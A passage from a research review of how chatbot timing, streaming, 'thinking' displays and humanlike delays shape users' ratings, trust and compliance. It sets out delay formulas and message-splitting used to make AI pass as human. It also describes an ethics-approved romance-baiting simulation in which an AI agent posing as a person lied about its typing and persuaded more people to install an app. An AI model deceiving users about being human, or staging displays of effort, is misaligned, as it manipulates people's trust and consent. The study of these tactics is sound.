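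Buell and Norton tested whether the running list raises ratings simply by informing people, who may not realize how many sites a travel search covers. Some of the 143 participants saw a list of about 100 sites before the search, then waited 30 seconds with only the progress bar. They guessed that the service had searched 53 sites on average, compared with 28 among people who watched the running list, but they rated the service lower (4.49 versus 5.13). People who waited 30 seconds with neither list rated it 3.82, compared with 4.76 for an instant result.

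Believing that the site had searched more places therefore didn't make people value it more. Buell and Norton's explanation is that people who watch the work feel the service is trying hard for them, become grateful, and return the favor by valuing it more. The questionnaire answers fit this sequence, but the researchers measured perceived effort and gratitude without varying either separately, so the order of cause and effect is partly an assumption.

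Their fourth experiment varied the stated amount of work: the site searched either 3 or 36 other sites. Everyone waited 30 seconds, and the best flight was the same. Among 116 people, showing the work raised the average rating from 4.46 to 4.89, while the number of sites had no detectable effect. This is the best evidence that the display matters more than the labor, but the display's benefit was clear only with 36 sites (5.16 compared with 4.47), not with three (4.65 compared with 4.44). A test found no reliable difference between those two benefits, but with so few people it could easily have missed one.

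Visible effort can also count against a service. In the last experiment, 280 people used a mock dating site that found them a "perfect match". When the match's photo was unattractive, people who had watched the site work for 15 seconds rated it 2.47, compared with 3.24 for people who got the same match instantly. After 30 seconds of visible work, the rating was 2.10. When the photo was attractive, the rating was 4.06 after 15 seconds of visible work and 3.34 for an instant result, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .09). On this evidence, an operator whose chatbot gives weak answers would do better not to display signs of effort.

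### Panels of "thinking"

A travel site lists the steps it is taking, but a chatbot can also describe its attitude to the user. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested this with 234 American adults. Each participant told a chatbot about a problem with a habit and a recent situation that had caused difficult feelings, and received a short suggestion for each.

For two of the three groups, a panel of "thinking" text appeared for five seconds before the suggestion. In the supportive version, the chatbot listed aims such as providing a safe environment and validating the user's feelings. In the expert version, it wrote that it would base its guidance on reliable knowledge and best practices. The third group saw no panel.

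| Average rating | Supportive panel | Expert panel | No panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Emotional responsiveness (0 to 100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Desire to use it again (1 to 7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

Compared with no panel, the supportive panel reliably raised warmth and emotional responsiveness, and the expert panel reliably raised understanding and trust. The gains in warmth and trust were each about 0.4 standard deviations. Neither panel had a reliable effect on the desire to use the chatbot again or on competence, which is odd given that the expert panel was written to convey expertise.

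The trust result is the least certain of these. Only one of the four questions in that scale is about trust, and the other three are about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions. Cox and colleagues also tested seven outcomes, and the overall trust result (p = .040) would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The panel added both text and a five-second wait, so comparing people who saw it with people who didn't can't show which of the two made the difference. The two panels can be compared more cleanly because both lasted five seconds. The supportive one scored ten points higher on emotional responsiveness (p = .047), which suggests that the wording matters. The effect of a five-second wait with an empty panel remains unknown. Because such a panel adds text, a company that uses one changes the content of the reply as well as its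 delivery.

The panel was also unconnected to how the chatbot arrived at its suggestion. GPT-4o wrote the panel from a prompt asking for a statement of the chatbot's values and intentions, and wrote the suggestion from a separate prompt that was the same for all three groups. People who saw the expert panel were promised well-grounded advice, but their advice came from the same instructions as everyone else's. One of them wrote that the panel "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources", though there was no basis for that assurance.

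Several participants wrote that the panel made them more willing to follow the suggestion. This is the study's closest evidence of compliance, since Cox and colleagues didn't check whether anyone went to bed earlier or apologized to their partner. Others were disappointed when a grand statement of intent was followed by a brief, generic tip. One complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome", much as the dating site's users rated it lower when it displayed effort but found poor matches. Some people in the supportive group found the panel patronizing or fake.

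Cox and colleagues also describe an experiment by Schmidmaier and colleagues that put such statements where the typing dots would normally go. A mental health chatbot displayed brief reflections such as "That makes me sad" while the user waited, and this raised ratings of its empathy. A statement like this implies that someone is there who can feel sad, whereas dots imply at most that someone is writing.

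### What current products show

Reasoning models generate written reasoning, called a trace, before they answer, so a thinking display in a current product can reflect a real process. Its accuracy depends on how closely the trace matches the model's computation and how closely the display matches the trace.

Companies usually alter the trace before users see it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all show what seem to be summaries instead of the trace itself. *ReTrace* (2025) describes interfaces of the time as tending to "dump or hide" traces, with little effort to make them useful. There is a decent case for summarizing, since raw traces from the model DeepSeek R1 demanded more mental effort and caused more frustration than summaries did in the user studies in *Do Cognitively Interpretable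 Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025). But a summary can leave out a doubt or a wrong turn, and the user has no way to know.

The trace isn't a faithful record of the computation either. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, don't treat it as one, citing work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which models' written reasoning misrepresented the factors that determined their answers. So a summary on the screen is an edited version of a text that may itself be inaccurate.

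Even so, a reasoning model's trace, unlike the panel in Cox's experiment, can change the answer, because the model generates its answer with the trace as part of its input.

People may like these displays even if the displays don't help them judge answers. Palod and colleagues gave 125 high school graduates eight hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents each time they judged one correctly. People who saw only the answer accepted 57.3% of the answers as correct. The rate was 58.5% with a summary of the reasoning and 64.5% with the full trace.

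Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their own figures don't bear this out very well. Of the answers people accepted, 41.9% were wrong in the group that saw the trace and 47.3% in the group that saw only the answer. Since half of all the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted works out as follows:

with the trace: 0.645 × 0.419 ÷ 0.5 = 54%

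with the answer only: 0.573 × 0.473 ÷ 0.5 = 54%

The same calculation for right answers gives acceptance rates of about 75% with the trace and 60% without. The trace seems to have made people more willing to accept right answers but not wrong ones, as a useful explanation should. The charge of mere persuasion better fits another version in the study, an explanation written afterwards to argue that the answer was correct. People who read it accepted about 58% of the wrong answers, but with 25 people in each group, a gap of four points could easily be chance. The summary, which is closest to what most users now see, hardly changed how many answers people accepted.

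Lim and colleagues had 50 people compare six ways of laying out a model's reasoning, and planted errors in some of them. Participants preferred layouts that divided the problem into a plan or a series of subproblems, but they were better at finding the errors in a plain step-by-step trace. With the layouts they preferred, they raised more false alarms about correct reasoning and reported high trust but little willingness to check.

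## Text that unfolds and text that appears at once

Streaming also shows the user work in progress. To save computing costs, operators store answers and show them all at once when someone repeats a question, which removes this display without changing the text. In the spring of 2026, the French government's chatbot-comparison site showed stored answers at random, and visitors judged them much more harshly than fresh ones.

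### An accidental lottery

On the compar:IA site, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for one or call it a tie. The site names the models only afterwards. Its designers expected faster models to have an advantage. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) warn in *compar:IA* that voters may perceive faster answers as more fluent or reliable, whatever their content.

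On March 16, 2026, the site began to store answers. When a visitor's opening prompt matched one that the same model had recently answered, the software chose at random whether to ask the model for a fresh answer or replay a stored one. Chen and colleagues found this rule in the site's public code and realized that it amounted to random assignment.

The site's developers tried to make replays look like fresh answers. To imitate streaming, their code released the stored text in about 15 pieces, with a 0.2-second pause after each. But a server fault cut the pause short whenever the other model produced text, so the median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer to the same set of prompts. Both answers appeared only once both models had started, so neither had a head start. The replay then filled in almost instantly, usually while the other answer was still streaming.

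Up to May 18, Chen and colleagues counted 11,699 answers that the draw could have affected, and 65% of them were replays. They compared replayed and fresh answers from the same model to the same prompt. Visitors who got replayed answers were as experienced as those who got fresh ones and came at similar times of day. The replayed answers were also only 1.3% longer, so the draw seems to have been fair.

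Voters picked a winner, rather than declaring a tie, in 474 comparisons between a replayed answer and a fresh one. The replayed answer won 22% of these decisive votes. In the main analysis, which compares answers to the same prompt, replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 17 to 34).

Every stored answer had once been fresh, so the researchers could also compare the same text in both forms. Among the 265 texts that received decisive votes in both, a text won on average 57% of these votes when it unfolded and 29% when it appeared at once. Delivery wasn't always random, because the first visitor to ask a question always got a fresh answer. But the comparison rules out different wording as the cause, and the drop was just as large (28 points) among the 44 texts that were eligible for random assignment every time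 they appeared.

Voters could also label the answers. When the site replayed a text all at once instead of streaming it, the text fell 23 points relative to its rival on "complete" and rose 12 points on "superficial" and 7 on "incorrect". So people were more likely to call the same words wrong when they appeared all at once. But the labels were optional and came with the vote, so some voters may have been justifying a choice they had already made, and the labels don't prove that anyone came to doubt a particular fact.

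### How far the penalty extends

The 25.8 points apply only to decisive votes, and most visitors never voted. Across all eligible answers, 11.2% won a vote and 11.0% lost one without a replay. A replay lowered the first share by 1.5 points and raised the second by 2.3 points. It had no detectable effect on whether the visitor asked a second question.

The lottery also applied only to prompts that people repeated, which are an odd set. One prompt accounts for 19% of the eligible answers and ten prompts for 62%. Many are short questions, such as what the capital of France is. Two models will answer that in nearly the same way, so a voter has little besides the delivery to judge.

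But trivial questions can't explain the whole result. More than half of the decisive votes (545 of 1,005) were between answers averaging over 1,500 characters, and the penalty in those votes was 48 points, compared with 19 points for answers under 300 characters. These estimates are imprecise, and a separate test found no reliable trend with length. It is therefore unclear whether the penalty is larger for longer answers, but it doesn't seem to disappear for them.

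A more serious limit is that visitors usually saw the instant answer beside one that was still unfolding, whereas an ordinary chatbot shows one answer at a time. Visitors could also give a single answer a thumbs-up, which allows a rough check of how much this contrast mattered. When both answers were fresh, each had a 5.6% chance of a thumbs-up. For a replayed answer, the chance was 3.0 percentage points lower beside a fresh answer, but only 1.4 points lower beside another replay. About half of the penalty therefore remained without the contrast, and the 1.4-point drop is the better guide for ordinary chatbots.

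### When an unfolding answer takes longer

If people penalize an answer for appearing instantly, they might reward one that unfolds more slowly than usual. Chen and colleagues tested this with 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which both answers were streamed. The median answer took 20 seconds.

Long answers and difficult questions take more time, so comparing slow answers with fast ones would be misleading. The researchers therefore measured how slow each answer was compared with what was normal for its model, length and amount of reasoning. This measure could still reflect something about the question, so they looked for delays unrelated to the question.

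Congestion caused delays that didn't depend on the visitor's question. A model's provider was busier on some days than on others, and while the site's server waited for one slow provider, other visitors' requests had to wait too. For each answer, Chen and colleagues calculated how slowly the same model had answered *other* visitors that day. If a visitor's votes change with that number, the visitor's own question can't be the reason, and the delay probably is. Economists call such a number an instrumental variable.

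The method works only if congestion is unrelated to who visits and what they ask, and affects visitors only through the wait. Prompts, topics and visitors' experience were about the same on congested days, which supports the first assumption. The second is less certain, because models wrote somewhat less reasoning on congested days and a blocked server can also slow the rest of the page.

Slower answers gained no detectable votes. The 95% interval for the effect of doubling the time runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4, whereas an answer with twice as much text won about 9.6 points more often. An analysis that ignores which model was on the left gives a loss of about 4.6 points per doubling of time. The data are therefore better evidence against a reward for slowness than against a penalty.

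Overall, 23% of visitors asked a second question, and this follow-up rate fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. The drop was concentrated in the slowest fifth of conversations. Chen and colleagues ranked conversations by how slow they were for their type and divided them into tenths. The follow-up rate hardly changed across the fastest eight tenths, where median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. It was 0.9 points lower in the next tenth, with a median wait of 55 seconds, and 3.6 points lower in the slowest, with a median of 111 seconds. The estimate based on congestion alone is a similar average drop of 1.4 points per doubling, but it is only just distinguishable from zero.

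Visitors to compar:IA know that they are testing models, so the researchers repeated the analysis on ordinary chats from WildChat, which gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their conversations. The sample contains 4,378,514 replies from April 2023 to July 2025. The median reply took 6 seconds, and users sent another message after 39% of replies. This time the researchers compared models in use during the same hour. By their congestion estimate, doubling a 6-second wait lowered the chance of another message by about 1.1 percentage points.

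The loss came mainly from later replies in a conversation and from GPT-3.5, an old model. For GPT-4-class and o1 models, the congestion estimate was slightly positive but indistinguishable from zero. The two sources also differ on which waits matter. On compar:IA, only long waits were associated with a clear loss, whereas in WildChat most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth. Neither source gives an operator a reason to slow down an answer that is already unfolding.

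These findings don't contradict the higher thoughtfulness ratings that Tan and colleagues found, because their experiment delayed only the first word. The replays on compar:IA removed the streaming, and congestion lengthened the total time to the last word.

The votes on compar:IA could hardly have measured the effect of a delayed first word, because a model that was slow to start also delayed the other model's response.

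### The pace of the text

The replay lottery compared a normal stream with almost no stream. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025) tested five ways of displaying text to find out whether some speeds are better than others. The 297 participants imagined they were writing something, such as a business email or a story for young adults. They read an opening passage and pressed a button, and an AI continuation appeared one character at a time. The researchers had prepared all the texts in advance and randomly matched them with display styles. Each participant saw every style twice.

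Three styles showed the text in the normal order at different speeds. The other two ran at the medium speed, but one added characters from the end backwards and the other added them in random order.

| Average rating (−2 to 2) | Slow (160 words a minute) | Medium (600) | Fast (6,000) | Backwards (600) | Random order (600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable to read | 0.87 | 1.09 | 0.85 | −0.10 | −0.31 |
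| Quality of the text | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Like a human | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Trustworthy | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Would use it | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The medium speed, which is a little faster than most people read, scored highest for judged quality, although Zhou and colleagues had predicted that the display would make no difference. Its lead over the slow speed is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to put much weight on. Its lead over the fast speed is clearer but still small. The researchers found no reliable differences in trust or willingness to use the tool among the three speeds in normal order.

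Liu and colleagues built their token pacer on the assumption that text appearing faster than the user reads is no better for the user. In Zhou's experiment, such text was slightly worse, at least for comfort and perceived quality.

These effects are much smaller than the one on compar:IA. If people voted for whichever text they rated higher, and their ratings varied as much as in this experiment, the fast text would win about 45% of votes against the medium one, whereas replays won 22% against fresh answers. Several differences between the settings might explain the gap. For example, Zhou's participants didn't see two texts side by side, and they were judging additions to writing they had only imagined doing. The text also didn't appear all at once, since even at 6,000 words a minute, a 100-word passage takes a second to unfold.

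The size of each piece of text may matter as well as the speed. According to a summary by Chen and colleagues, Jin and Gong (2026) found in *"Word-by-Word" or "Line-by-Line" Presentation?* that people accept AI responses more readily when the text appears word by word rather than line by line. Jin and Gong attribute this to word-by-word text being more immersive. The advantage was smaller when users needed to understand the content, so the format may hold people's attention without helping them follow an argument.

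### Visible effort or easier reading

There are two main explanations for why people prefer text that unfolds. One is that they take the unfolding as a sign of work. This would extend the labor illusion to the answer itself, so that an answer that appears at once seems to have taken no effort. The other is that unfolding text is easier to read, or at least holds attention better, while people skim a block that appears at once.

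Replaying a stored answer at a readable pace helps the user if unfolding text is easier to read. If it only makes the system seem to have put in more work, the slower replay improves the user's opinion of an answer that is no better.

Both explanations predict that instant text will do worse than text that unfolds. They also predict that slowing the unfolding text further won't help, since the displayed work stays the same and a pace slower than reading doesn't make the text easier to follow. The votes on compar:IA fit both explanations.

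Zhou's backwards and random displays support the reading explanation. They ran at the same speed as the medium display, so the software looked busy for just as long, but people rated the texts lower. The lower ratings may be partly because the display looked broken, though. One participant wrote that it "almost even seemed like it was erroring at first".

Participants' comments support both explanations. One preferred the slower speeds "because I could read along as it appeared". Another liked the slow display because it gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power", which made the answer seem accurate. Others described differences that the display can't have caused, such as the slow version giving too much detail and the random one being more creative. People evidently judged the text itself by how it appeared, which is easier to explain by their impression of the writer than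 by comfort.

The reading explanation is also somewhat hard to reconcile with compar:IA. A replayed answer stayed on the screen while the other unfolded, so visitors had more time to read it. For the explanation to hold, they must have skimmed it anyway. That is quite possible, since moving text nearby is distracting and a long block of text is uninviting, but the data don't record what anyone read.

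Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the two. Everyone would get the same answer, starting and finishing at the same times. Some readers would see it unfold at a readable pace, while others would see most of it arrive in a burst at the end. Half of each group would learn beforehand that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did.

If people prefer unfolding text because it looks like effort, this disclosure about the software should weaken the preference. If they prefer it because it is easier to read, the disclosure should make no difference. Before giving their overall opinion, readers would also estimate how likely a specific, checkable claim was to be true. That would show whether delivery changes what people believe or only the reasons they give for a vote.

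If social response theory is right, readers could still have the impression after the disclosure that effort went into the answer, and the effect of that impression could be mistaken for an effect of easier reading. Asking readers how much work seemed to go into the answer and testing what they remember of it would help distinguish the two.

### Delivery and the ranking of models

Votes like those on compar:IA feed public leaderboards, which many people read as rankings of how well models write. Termignon and colleagues describe the site's own leaderboard, which it has published since November 2025 and updates weekly. It uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength so that

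chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

Two models that write equally well should each win half of the decisive votes between them and get the same strength. If the site replayed every answer from one model and streamed every answer from the other, the replay penalty alone would reduce the first model's chance of winning to about 24%. Its strength would then be about a third of the other model's (24 ÷ 76).

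The real distortion was probably far smaller. Only 1,574 votes, about 1% of those in the data that Chen and colleagues used, came from conversations with an answer eligible for replay. Among eligible answers in the same week, replays tended to come from somewhat smaller models, so the distortion may have hurt those models slightly more.

A model's normal speed could be a more lasting problem. The congestion study compared each model with its own usual pace, so it can't show whether voters favor models that are always slow or always fast. A model that fills the screen in a fraction of a second would look much like a replay and might lose votes for being fast, the opposite of what the site's designers feared.

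An arena can prevent this by showing both answers the same way. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI video generators, partly does this by disabling its voting buttons until both videos have loaded and started playing together. For text, a site could store both answers and release them at the same pace. It could also record how it delivered each answer and adjust the scores for any effect, as some arenas already do for answer length. The public compar:IA data mark replayed answers, so anyone who uses the votes to rank or train models can leave those out.

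Leaderboards that compare writing should deliver every model's text in the same way, while those that compare the experience of using each model should let delivery affect the votes. Votes alone would still miss part of that experience. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing follow-up rates alongside them to capture the downside of waiting.

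## Imitating a person who texts: message splitting, timed replies and compliance

A chatbot's text usually appears gradually, but in a messaging app each message arrives whole, after a gap in which the other person was presumably reading, thinking and typing. Software meant to pass for a person in such an app has to delay its replies in the same way. It may also split a long reply into several short messages, as many people do.

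Software that imitates a person texting could affect compliance more than an ordinary chatbot, because a user who doesn't know it is software may believe a person is there and comply with a request as a favor to a friend. Users who know they are talking to software can at most feel as if a person were there.

### A formula for the gap

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, published the timing rule they used. In their version of Alan Turing's test, an interrogator texts with two partners at once, one a person and the other an AI system, and after at most five minutes picks the one who seems human. The 284 participants, some of them students and the rest recruited online, played 1,023 games that count toward the results. The software held back every AI message for this many seconds:

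delay = 1 + N(0.3, 0.03) × characters in the reply + N(0.03, 0.003) × characters in the previous message + Gamma(2.5, 0.25)

The 1 is a minimum wait. N(0.3, 0.03) is a random draw from a bell curve centered on 0.3, so each character of the reply adds about 0.3 seconds of "typing". Each character of the previous message adds about 0.03 seconds of "reading". The last term represents thinking and is drawn from a lopsided distribution in which most values are small and a few are much larger.

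For a 20-character reply to a 40-character message, the average wait is:

1 + (0.3 × 20) + (0.03 × 40) + (2.5 × 0.25) = 1 + 6 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 8.8 seconds

This assumes that the 0.25 is a scale, which multiplies the 2.5. Jones and Bergen don't label the number, so it could also be a rate, which divides the 2.5. The thinking time would then average 10 seconds instead of 0.6, and the whole wait would average 18.2 seconds. A scale is more likely, because they describe the delays as short and because the usual functions in Python, which they used for at least one of their systems, expect a scale. With a scale of 0.25, the thinking time would exceed 1.5 seconds in only about one message in thirty.

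*Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human-Chatbot Interaction* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2022) calls a delay like this "dynamic" because it depends on the message, while a "static" delay is always the same length. A dynamic delay can also influence what the model writes. One of the prompts in the Turing test mentioned the delay of 0.3 seconds per character and told the model to keep most messages under 30 characters. The game allowed messages of up to 300 characters, but one that long would have been delayed by 90 seconds, nearly a third of the game.

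Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, used a slower rule. In their Personal Imitation Game, a language model impersonates the paper's lead author in text chats with his friends. The software waits ten seconds after a message arrives, or longer if the model needs more time to write, then releases the reply at 40 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 0.3 seconds per character, the same typing speed as in the Turing test. The two rules differ in the thinking time they allow before typing. A 20-character reply would take about 16 seconds in this game and 8.8 in the Turing test, though if the 0.25 is a rate, the two rules nearly agree.

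Wellyanto and colleagues also measured how long people took in the same chats. The median human turn took 26 seconds, but some much longer turns raised the average to 35. The software took about 25 seconds nearly every time, so it matched the typical human turn but didn't vary as people did. The human times may be a little high, since the lead author was chatting with two friends at once in 20 of the games.

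### Whether the timing fooled anyone

All the AI systems in the Turing test used the same delay formula, yet their results varied widely. In the table, "persona" means the model was prompted to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA is a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

| AI system | Prompt | Share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human |
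|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | No persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 21% |

Humanlike timing wasn't enough to pass as human, since GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA. The two GPT-4.5 rows are a cleaner comparison because they use the same model. Changing its prompt doubled the share of interrogators who took it for the human.

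But the prompt may also have changed the timing. The systems shared a formula that makes longer messages take longer to arrive, with a 100-character message needing about 30 seconds of "typing". The persona asked for very short replies, so if the models wrote more without it, they also kept the interrogator waiting longer.

We don't know how much the delay helped, because no AI system in the experiment replied instantly. Instant replies might well have given GPT-4.5 away, in which case it needed the delay to reach 73%, even though the delay alone wasn't enough. The interrogators' stated reasons don't settle this. About 27% concerned the partner's writing style, and 23% concerned how the exchange went, including remarks that the conversation went more smoothly with one partner.

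The Personal Imitation Game has the same gap. Its 20 participants thought they were trying to tell their friend, the author, from someone impersonating him, and didn't know that an AI was playing. They picked the AI as the real author in 7 of the 10 rounds where it played against another friend imitating him, and in 7 of the 20 rounds where it played against the author himself. Neither result is distinguishable from guessing.

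When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six people said they had suspected it, but none of them mentioned response times. The imitation of timing may have been good, or people may pay little attention to timing when they work out who is texting them. An earlier round of the study, with 30 people and no AI, gives some support to the second explanation. Those players seldom mentioned response speed as a clue to someone's identity and relied more on word choice, typos, emojis and signs of personality. But everyone in that round typed at human speed, and a partner who answered every message within half a second might have drawn more comment.

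Both studies measured whom participants picked as the human or as the real friend. Neither study asked participants to do anything for their partner, so neither measured compliance.

### One reply in several messages

Message splitting means sending one reply as several short messages with gaps between them. Language models don't do this by default. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* that they tend to produce a single polished block, while people who text often send fragments.

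Splitting a reply into several messages changes its timing even when the words stay the same. Suppose software using the Turing test's formula has a 60-character reply to a 40-character message. If it sends the reply as one message, the text appears after about 20.8 seconds, of which 18 are typing time. If it splits the reply into three 20-character messages and adds only typing time for the second and third, the three appear after about 8.8, 14.8 and 20.8 seconds. The user can start reading 12 seconds sooner, though the full reply takes just as long to arrive.

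In this respect splitting is a coarse form of streaming, so it might have similar benefits. The votes on compar:IA are hard to apply to splitting, however, because neither kind of delivery there resembles whole messages separated by silence. If Jin and Gong's result for word-by-word text means that smaller pieces generally work better, splitting would improve a reply less than streaming does. But most messaging apps don't stream text, so the practical alternative to three short messages is a single longer one.

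Unlike streaming, splitting can set off a separate phone notification for each message. It also lets the user answer the first part before the second arrives, and the software then has to drop the rest of its reply, revise it or send it anyway.

One participant in the Personal Imitation Game found it odd that a message "responded to everything at once", like a summary. The software may have caused this, since it set aside any messages that arrived while the model was composing a reply. The next reply then had to deal with all of them, whereas a person would more likely have answered them one at a time.

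Jones and Bergen's game didn't involve splitting, because each player could send only one message at a time. The short messages in the game were due to a prompt that asked for few words. Gressel and colleagues did use splitting, but always together with many other humanlike features. None of these studies compares the same words sent as one message and as several, so they provide no estimate of how splitting affects trust or compliance.

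### A week of texting with a stranger

Gressel and colleagues come closest to measuring compliance. They study romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend someone by text over weeks or months and then press them to put money into fake investments. To test whether an AI system could build the trust this fraud relies on, the researchers ran a harmless simulation of the friendship stage, with approval from an ethics board.

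Twenty-two people texted with two strangers for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants believed the study was about how people form relationships online and that both strangers were human. One was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent whose software delayed its replies, split long ones and added small typos. On the last day, each stranger asked the participant to install a harmless app.

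About 46% of participants did what the AI partner asked, compared with 18% for the human partner. They also rated the AI partner higher on overall trust (p = .007) and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages.

About ten people complied with the AI and four with the human, which is a large difference but based on few people. Because everyone received both requests, an exact test would use only the people who agreed to one and refused the other. It would give p = .03 if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and p = .07 if one of the four refused the AI. The trust ratings are firmer evidence because they use every participant's answers to many questions.

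The requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI partner a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some people who would install a productivity app have no interest in puzzles. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have controlled for this.

Even if the AI partner really was more persuasive, timing is only one possible reason. The agent also had a detailed persona, remembered earlier conversations, restarted conversations that had lapsed, and wrote different things from the human partner. Gressel and colleagues attribute its success mainly to attentiveness. Participants described it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive".

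The designers delayed the agent's replies to keep it from answering with mechanical speed, but its promptness could still have helped it. It replied within minutes and could keep that up all day. The researchers had the human partners take part as regular work to keep them available, but a person may still be slower or less consistent. If participants warmed to whichever partner was more available, part of the AI's advantage came from being prompt and only a little from seeming human.

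The agent's designers assumed that instant replies would immediately expose it. That is plausible, but no participant in the study chatted with a version that replied instantly. Some participants did have doubts during the week, usually because the partner seemed to know so much. One, who had found the partner suspiciously kind, was reassured when it claimed to be typing between work projects. This explanation of its texting was false, much like the made-up account of how a chatbot worked that raised trust in the astronomy videos.

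After the week ended, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 people correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people may have reinterpreted oddities they had explained away at the time. The result also suggests that the imitation worked partly because nobody had been told to look for a machine, as interrogators in the Turing test are. This is relevant to rules that require operators to disclose that a user is talking to AI, because a single sentence of disclosure was enough here for nearly everyone to identify the AI partner.

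Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, for reasons the researchers considered unrelated to the study. Since each participant texted with both partners, this shouldn't favor either one, but those who stayed may have been unusually willing to chat with strangers. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The study is decent evidence that a complete imitation of an attentive person can persuade people to do small favors, but how much the texting rhythm contributed is unclear.

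### Chatbots and people in customer service

*Estimating the Impact of “Humanizing” Customer Service Chatbots* (Schanke and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment with an American clothing retailer that buys back used clothes. Customers described their clothes to a chatbot and received a cash offer, and those who accepted printed a shipping label. Customers were randomly assigned to more or less humanlike versions of the chatbot.

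According to Chen and colleagues, the humanlike cues changed whether customers accepted the offers, a decision with a financial consequence. Gnewuch and colleagues list the experiment among those that gave a chatbot delayed replies, so timing was part of the treatment. But the finding concerns humanlike cues in general, so the delay could have contributed much of the effect or none of it.

*Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026) reports another field experiment in which customers were wrong about who was replying. Over a year, a company gave the human agents who answered its customers by chat a tool that suggested replies, with different agents receiving it on different dates. The data cover 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations.

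With the tool, human agents replied 22% faster, and customers' sentiment improved more over the conversation. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary of the research, adds that the agents' messages became more empathetic and informative. The link between faster replies and happier customers fits work by Hart and colleagues (2026), also cited by Chen and colleagues, in which quick replies between people signaled responsiveness and raised the chance of being hired.

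The exception was customers who moved to a human agent after a chatbot failed to understand them. Quick replies seemed attentive in other conversations, but these customers had just been dealing with a bot, so they took very quick replies as a sign that they were still talking to one, and their sentiment fell. Slower replies improved it.

This is good evidence that people use reply speed to judge who is writing, at least when they have a reason to wonder. The delay in this case would have helped customers correctly conclude that a person was there, while a similar delay in the Turing test supported a wrong conclusion.

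The problem may be greatest with new agents. Zhang and Narayandas estimate that the tool would cut a brand-new agent's response time by about 70%, much more than the average. A novice who suddenly answers that fast may look especially like software. They don't report that customers mistook new agents for bots more often, so this is a guess.

The company randomized when agents got the tool, not how fast they replied. The tool affected the wording of replies as well as their speed, and a customer who has just struggled with a chatbot might also react badly to a suggested reply that sounds as if a chatbot wrote it. Fast and slow conversations may also differ in other ways, such as how complicated the customer's question is.

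The staggered rollout may also have distorted the estimate. The main analysis compares agents who get the tool later partly with agents who already have it, which is a problem if the tool's effect changes over time. The researchers repeated the analysis with a method that avoids this, and the overall effects on speed and sentiment held up. They didn't recheck the result about failed chatbots, because the method pools each agent's conversations by day and can't separate those that began with a chatbot error. They found no sign that the overall effects changed over time, so the distortion is probably small, but the finding about mistaken identity is less secure than the finding that the tool helped.

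## Pauses and check-ins in supportive and companion chat

In customer service, a pause mainly affects how users see the chatbot. In a conversation about something painful, it might also help the user, since counselors often stay silent to give a client time to think or continue. Jiang, Chen and colleagues built a chatbot that copies counselors' pauses and tested it with 50 people (*Hear You in Silence*, 2026). Companion products, which people use as friends or partners for months, also involve timing over hours and days, such as deciding when to message a user who has been away.

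### Silences copied from counselors

Jiang and colleagues chose ten counseling videos from YouTube, each 20 to 60 minutes long. Three researchers recorded what the client had just said, how long the counselor stayed silent and what the counselor said next. They sorted 289 such moments into five kinds, one of which involves no silence. The last column shows how often their chatbot later used each kind.

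| Kind | What prompts it | Silence in the videos | Uses in the videos | Uses by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective silence | The client describes an experience or feeling | 1–2 s | 62 | 70 |
| Facilitative silence | The client is vague or trails off | 2–3 s | 91 | 144 |
| Empathic silence | The client is stuck in a harsh belief or absorbed in an emotion | 2–15 s | 46 | 110 |
| Holding space | The client expresses intense pain | 3–16 s | 6 | 8 |
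| Immediate response | The client asks for information or advice | None | 84 | 94 |

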